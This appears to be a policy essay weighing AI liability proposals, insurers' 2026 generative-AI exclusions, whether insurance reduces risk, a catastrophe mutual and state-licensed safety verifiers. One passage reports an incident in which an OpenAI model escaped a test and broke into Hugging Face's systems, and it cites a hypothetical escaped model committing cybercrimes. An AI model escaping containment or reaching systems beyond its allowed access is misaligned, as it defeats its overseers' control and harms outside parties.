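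Trout also expects courts to estimate the risk of catastrophe inconsistently and without much of the available information. Weil answers that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on such an estimate, and that a jury would at least make it after seeing how the system failed. This advantage is limited because Weil also says the estimate must reflect what the developer knew or should have known when it trained or deployed the system, and must not be raised just because an accident happened. The accident can show the jury which dangers to examine, but the jury still has to judge how likely those dangers looked beforehand.

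Trout warns that developers might also respond to such an uncertain penalty by hiring better lawyers instead of making their systems safer. Weil's insurance requirement would help, because a premium is a definite cost that developers pay before deployment. But it would help only with liabilities that insurers can price and are allowed to pay.

Weil concedes the most on Trout's remaining objection, that related accidents may be hard to find. He accepts that the threat of punitive damages will not deter developers and their insurers enough if they are confident that warning accidents will be rare. He sees no strong reason to expect this, but he gives no estimate of how common such accidents will be. Under his formula, a developer that eliminated every small accident would owe no punitive damages, even if the risk of catastrophe stayed the same, because there would be no injured person to bring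 a suit.

Trout would have the government collect the money in advance instead. Developers who train models using more than a set amount of computing power would have to join a federal programme and pay a fee for each training run. The fee would be based on the expected cost of disasters, as estimated from a regular survey of experts, including the developers. In return, the government would cover the developers' liability.

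To encourage honest answers, the survey would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that are more common than respondents predicted. If respondents expect 10% of the others to call a risk high and 25% do, the people who gave that answer earn more. In theory, respondents do best by answering honestly if they think enough of the others are doing the same. Developers would still want to understate the risk to lower their fees, so Trout suggests leaving out each developer's answers when calculating its own fee.

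Developers would pay the fee whether or not there had been a warning accident, which solves the worst problem with Weil's plan. But honest experts can still be wrong, and they have no record of AI catastrophes to check their estimates against. Trout criticises the nuclear programme for setting fees by a plant's maximum power, which gave operators no reward for running it more safely. Yet his own sample question is about how likely a disaster is for an AI trained with a given amount of computing, so unless the survey also covered individual developers, a careful one would pay as much as a careless one. For the risk of human extinction, the fee would simply be a tax, because no government could pay compensation afterwards.

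Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, lists problems that would remain even if courts adopted all his proposals. Developers would still do too little safety research, because their competitors can use the results for free. They could move to countries with weaker liability laws. Liability would do little if a government took over the leading developers, because governments are often immune from lawsuits and officials respond more to political pressure than to the prospect of damages. Some harms are too indirect for a court to assign to anyone. Successful claims are unlikely over election misinformation, or over published research that helps lagging developers catch up and pushes the leaders to take less care. An insurer has no financial reason to prevent such harms, because its customer would owe nothing for them.

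## Whether insurers would reduce AI risk or withdraw from it

Insurers facing a new danger can press their customers to reduce it or stop covering it. Fire insurers in the 1890s had good reason to press. They already covered fires regardless of cause, and more buildings were getting electric light every year. An insurer that excluded electrical fires would have had little to offer owners of wired buildings, and after each fire it would have had to prove that the wiring was the cause. Helping to fund a laboratory was probably cheaper than losing those customers.

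Many insurers already carry AI losses too, though few intended to. Their older policies neither mention AI nor charge for it, so the insurers may have to pay for AI losses by default. The industry calls this silent coverage. Rosanes, in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, reports an estimate by Trout and colleagues that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may be silent. AIUC, which published the estimate, sells the dedicated cover that would replace silent coverage. But the reinsurance broker Lockton Re, which CSIS quotes, also says that general liability insurers "do not currently model, underwrite, or price AI risks".

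These insurers therefore share the old fire insurers' motive to make a technology safer. But they can avoid the risk more cheaply by adding an exclusion when a policy comes up for renewal.

### The exclusions of 2026

The Insurance Services Office (ISO) drafts the forms that most American general liability insurers base their policies on. Its optional exclusions for generative AI took effect in January 2026. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes defamation) "arising out of" generative AI. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) notes that ISO's definition includes any machine-learning system that can create content or responses. A building contractor who used AI for one cost estimate could lose cover for a later claim that the estimate contributed to. The insurer W.R. Berkley has a broader exclusion for claims involving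 "any actual or alleged use" of AI. As CSIS points out, a business could then lose its cover just because a plaintiff mentioned AI in the complaint.

CSIS reports that more than 60 insurance groups have filed to use AI exclusions. State regulators rarely refuse these requests. CSIS cites a finding by The Information, a technology news outlet, that regulators had approved more than 80% of them by April. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, a Big "I" guide for insurance agents, gives a lower approval rate of about 41% for filings up to 21 April, but reports that regulators had refused fewer than 1%. Many of the rest were probably still awaiting a decision.

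An approved filing permits an insurer to use an exclusion, but the insurer may never use it. AIG, for example, says it has no current plans to use the one it filed. Rosanes, in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reports that the insurance marketplace Trades Coverage found 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions by 31 July, 2,369 of them in force. These records count filings rather than policies sold. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, found that even Joe Lam, who helped write ISO's exclusions, did not know how many insurers had adopted them. The filings show only that many insurers have secured the option to withdraw, which is weaker than CSIS's claim that insurers are regulating AI "by withdrawal".

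Customers give insurers a reason to limit AI exclusions. Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer whom Jergler interviewed, expects most kinds of policy to acquire some AI exclusion, but says that broad ones would put off buyers who now use AI throughout their businesses. Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, reports a similar warning from the insurance broker Marsh, which has seen very few claims so far. Nick Studer, a Marsh executive, said that where AI changes an existing risk, nobody will be able to separate it from the other causes of a loss. Marsh is paid to find cover for clients, so it would naturally oppose exclusions. Still, the same argument applied to electricity, and the more a business depends on AI, the less it will pay for a policy that excludes it.

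That pressure is weakest for very large losses, which few customers expect to suffer. Big “I” reports that insurers filed about 40% of their generative AI exclusions for umbrella and excess policies, which pay once a loss exceeds the customer's ordinary cover. Insurers may therefore keep covering everyday AI mistakes while withdrawing from the disasters that worry safety advocates most.

In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), law professors Abraham and Sharkey think that fears about the insurability of AI will prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted". They point out that silent coverage already exists, and expect policies that expressly cover AI to grow like cyber insurance, which went from almost nothing to a $16.6 billion business in the United States. They also advise courts to treat each kind of liability separately. Difficulty insuring AI defamation claims, for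 example, need not extend to bodily injury claims.

The early market gives some support to Abraham and Sharkey's prediction that businesses will be able to buy AI cover in the long run. The insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven product lines in June 2026, and underwriters at Beazley now ask how a customer governs its AI before they will offer cover. But Trades Coverage found no standalone policy from a state-licensed insurer that would restore the cover that contractors lose through the exclusions. When ISO dealt with cyber risks in general liability policies, businesses could already buy separate cyber cover. A gap of a few years would not refute their prediction. However, Abraham and Sharkey do not predict that AI cover would make AI safer, and experience with cyber insurance gives little reason to expect that it would.

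### Do insurers make their customers safer?

Regulation by insurance is the claim that insurers' prices, conditions and inspections reduce harm more than moral hazard increases it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) traces the argument through two law articles. In the first, from 2012, Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue compare insurers to regulators because both must judge how likely a harm is and which safety measures are worth taking. Insurers can charge careful customers less, inspect them, make them pay part of each loss, and refuse claims from those who broke the policy's terms.

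Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in 2022 with cases in which insurers did little to reduce harm. Some charged too little to win market share. Others helped customers avoid liability by ticking boxes or hiding information. Abraham also expects AI cover to be plentiful, which is consistent with this reply because a thriving insurance market need not reduce harm. He and Schwarcz accept that insurers sometimes do reduce it, so the dispute is over how often and under what conditions.

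Workers' compensation provides some of the best evidence that insurers can reduce risk. American laws of the 1910s made employers responsible for injuries at work, and insurers then sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) reports that better technology and safety practices cut injury rates by 50% between 1926 and 1945. Trout does not compare insured employers with uninsured ones, so the figure does not isolate the insurers' contribution. These insurers also had an easier job than AI insurers would, because injuries were common enough to count, inspectors could see unguarded machines, and the law had settled who paid.

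Cyber insurance is the main evidence against the view that insurers would reduce AI risk. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, describe how insurers sold this cover for more than two decades without learning to tell safe customers from unsafe ones. They usually sent a company a long questionnaire instead of inspecting its systems. A company could truthfully answer that it used encryption, but the form often didn't show how well it had set the encryption up. Insurers that looked more closely risked losing the customer to a competitor that asked fewer questions.

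Insurers could not measure the risk, so they set most premiums by a company's revenue or industry. Suppose a security measure costs $50,000 a year and reduces expected claims by $80,000. If the premium depends on revenue, the customer pays the $50,000 and the insurer keeps the $80,000, so the customer will buy the measure only if the insurer requires it or passes on enough of the saving.

Insurers also struggled to learn which security measures to require. After a cyberattack, they supplied lawyers to oversee the investigation, and those lawyers sometimes did not want anyone to record which safeguards had been in place, in case the record helped someone sue the customer. Without those records, insurers lacked evidence they needed to prevent later attacks. In 2019 and 2020, claims for ransomware, in which attackers lock a company's files and demand payment, rose far faster than insurers had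 expected, and insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. CSIS adds that insurers may have helped finance the attackers by reimbursing ransoms.

Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously and agree on some basic requirements, such as two-factor authentication. He also argues that because the business is profitable, insurers must be pricing the risk well enough overall. But premiums can exceed claims without any customer becoming safer. Even a crude premium, he adds, discourages excessive risk because it rises as a company does more business. It does, but only by rewarding the company for doing less business, since doing the same work more carefully would not lower the premium.

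To influence how developers build AI models, insurers would probably have to insure the developers themselves. OpenAI's standard terms cap its liability to a business customer at the previous twelve months' fees, so most of a large loss falls on the customer or the customer's insurer. That insurer can require the customer to supervise the model better, but it cannot fix the model. A fire insurer could not fix a bad socket either, but its customers could buy one from another manufacturer. Businesses have only a handful of leading AI developers to choose from, and CSIS reports that even large companies accept terms from them that they would refuse from other suppliers.

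### Trout's framework

Trout's 2025 article gives a way to work out when insuring developers would help. It begins with an ideal level of care, at which the last dollar spent on precautions prevents exactly a dollar of harm. Real companies usually differ from this ideal before anyone insures them, for reasons that Trout calls distortions. An AI developer may hurry because it fears losing the market. It may neglect safety research that its competitors could copy, or expect a government rescue after a disaster. Insurance then adds moral hazard, which lowers care further, and the insurer's own efforts raise it again:

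care with insurance = ideal care − distortions − moral hazard + insurer's efforts

Suppose the ideal level of care is 100 and distortions have reduced a developer's care to 60. Insurance lowers it further, to 45. If inspections and risk-based premiums then add 25, the developer ends at 70 and insurance has reduced harm. If the insurer only sends a questionnaire, which adds 5, the developer ends at 50, and the public would have been safer without the insurance. These numbers are invented, and Trout does not try to measure the real ones. His framework identifies the effects the two sides need to compare, but it cannot determine which is larger.

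It also explains why he wants insurers to concentrate on catastrophes. A developer whose product harms its own customers may lose them, so it already has some reason to be careful and an insurer has less to correct. Outsiders can't put the same pressure on a developer because they have no business to take elsewhere. Trout's example is a model that escapes during testing and commits major cybercrimes. In July 2026, OpenAI acknowledged a similar incident, in which one of its models broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI to enforce. The break-in did no substantial harm, but it was the kind of accident for which customers would have little reason to punish a developer.

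Moral hazard may also matter less for the largest disasters, which would ruin a developer with or without insurance. A $10 billion policy would hardly weaken the developer's reason to avoid such a disaster, while the insurer would have $10 billion at stake and a strong reason to inspect. For a $5 billion accident, the same policy could cover the entire loss, so moral hazard would be much stronger.

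### A mutual insurer for catastrophes

Trout would require the leading developers to insure against catastrophes but not routine losses. He would prefer them to buy this cover from a single specialised, non-profit mutual, and would not let them rely on a pure captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent company. A captive leaves the risk within the developer's own group and is poorly placed to refuse its owner. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered captives.

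The case for a single insurer resembles Trout's account of early fire insurance. A homeowner who builds in brick also protects the neighbours but gets nothing for protecting them, whereas an insurer that covers the whole street benefits from every brick house. Similarly, an insurer that covered all the leading developers would benefit from safety research no matter which of them used it. It would also avoid the competition that kept cyber insurers' checks light, because a developer could not threaten to move to a less demanding insurer.

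This answers one of Schwarcz and Wolff's objections, but not their point that nobody knows which safeguards work best. Trout replies that insurers have priced rare disasters well when they covered them knowingly. In the 1970s, American nuclear insurers expected one serious incident in every 400 years of operating a reactor, while the latest government report at the time estimated one in 20,000. Trout says the insurers were within the right order of magnitude. That is impressive given how little data they had, but nuclear designs changed slowly compared with AI models. Estimating well how often disasters happen also does not tell an insurer how to prevent them.

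The mutual's owners would be the companies it inspected. Trout relies on no single member controlling the board. Each member would also want the others to be careful, because it would help pay for their accidents. But the members would all gain from rules that let them release models quickly, and they might hesitate to show unreleased work to an insurer that their competitors partly owned. Because there would be only a few of them, they could easily agree on lenient rules. Independent directors and inspectors would help, but they would also give developers less reason to set up such a mutual voluntarily.

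Trout works for AIUC but finished this research before joining, and the company did not fund it. He accepts his critics' point that insurers may find lawyers a better investment than safety, but expects strict liability for catastrophes to counter this, since a developer would gain less by hiding evidence of carelessness. Schwarcz and Wolff prefer laws that make companies report their risks and safeguards, such as the one California passed in 2025. Trout supports that law too, and neither side expects insurers to make AI much safer without help from legislators.

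### Verifiers licensed by the state

Some legislators propose to give safety certificates legal force directly by licensing independent verification organisations, private bodies that check AI systems against safety goals. The idea comes from Fathom, a non-profit that also sponsored the CSIS paper recommending it.

According to CSIS, a Connecticut law signed in June 2026 lets the state license up to five verifiers in a trial that begins in July 2027. The state sets the safety goals, and the verifiers choose the technical tests. Participation is voluntary, but a company whose system passes can use the result as evidence if someone sues it.

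A bill in Ohio, still in committee in early August 2026, would give companies much more protection from liability. Courts would presume that a company was not liable for harms in the category a verifier had checked. To overcome the presumption, an injured person would need clear and convincing evidence that the company had committed intentional misconduct, materially misled the verifier, or concealed a serious risk that it discovered later. As CSIS describes the bill, proof of ordinary carelessness would not be enough.

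Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, and Zeltser makes a similar objection to AIUC-1. CSIS replies that the state would license the verifiers and that both states' measures bar verifiers' staff from owning shares in the companies they check. Those rules remove one conflict of interest, but a verifier would still depend on fees from companies that could hire a more lenient one. Licensing would prevent this leniency only if the state noticed it and was willing to withdraw a verifier's licence.

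CSIS also expects insurers to remain careful because they would still have their own money at stake. Ohio's liability shield would undermine that argument. If a certificate meant that a careless developer usually owed nothing, the developer would have less reason to take care, and its insurer would have less reason to check because it would have little to pay. This would be a form of moral hazard in which victims, rather than an insurer, bear the loss. Connecticut's approach carries less of this danger because a court can weigh the certificate against other evidence.

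Legislators can also make certificates hard to avoid by punishing companies that go without them. A bipartisan draft bill released by members of Congress in June 2026 would require companies that develop the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire a licensed verifier, which would check them every six months. Each violation could cost a company up to $1 million a day. Such a requirement is closer to how city ordinances and OSHA made manufacturers seek UL's mark, and it does not depend on insurers deciding to cover AI.
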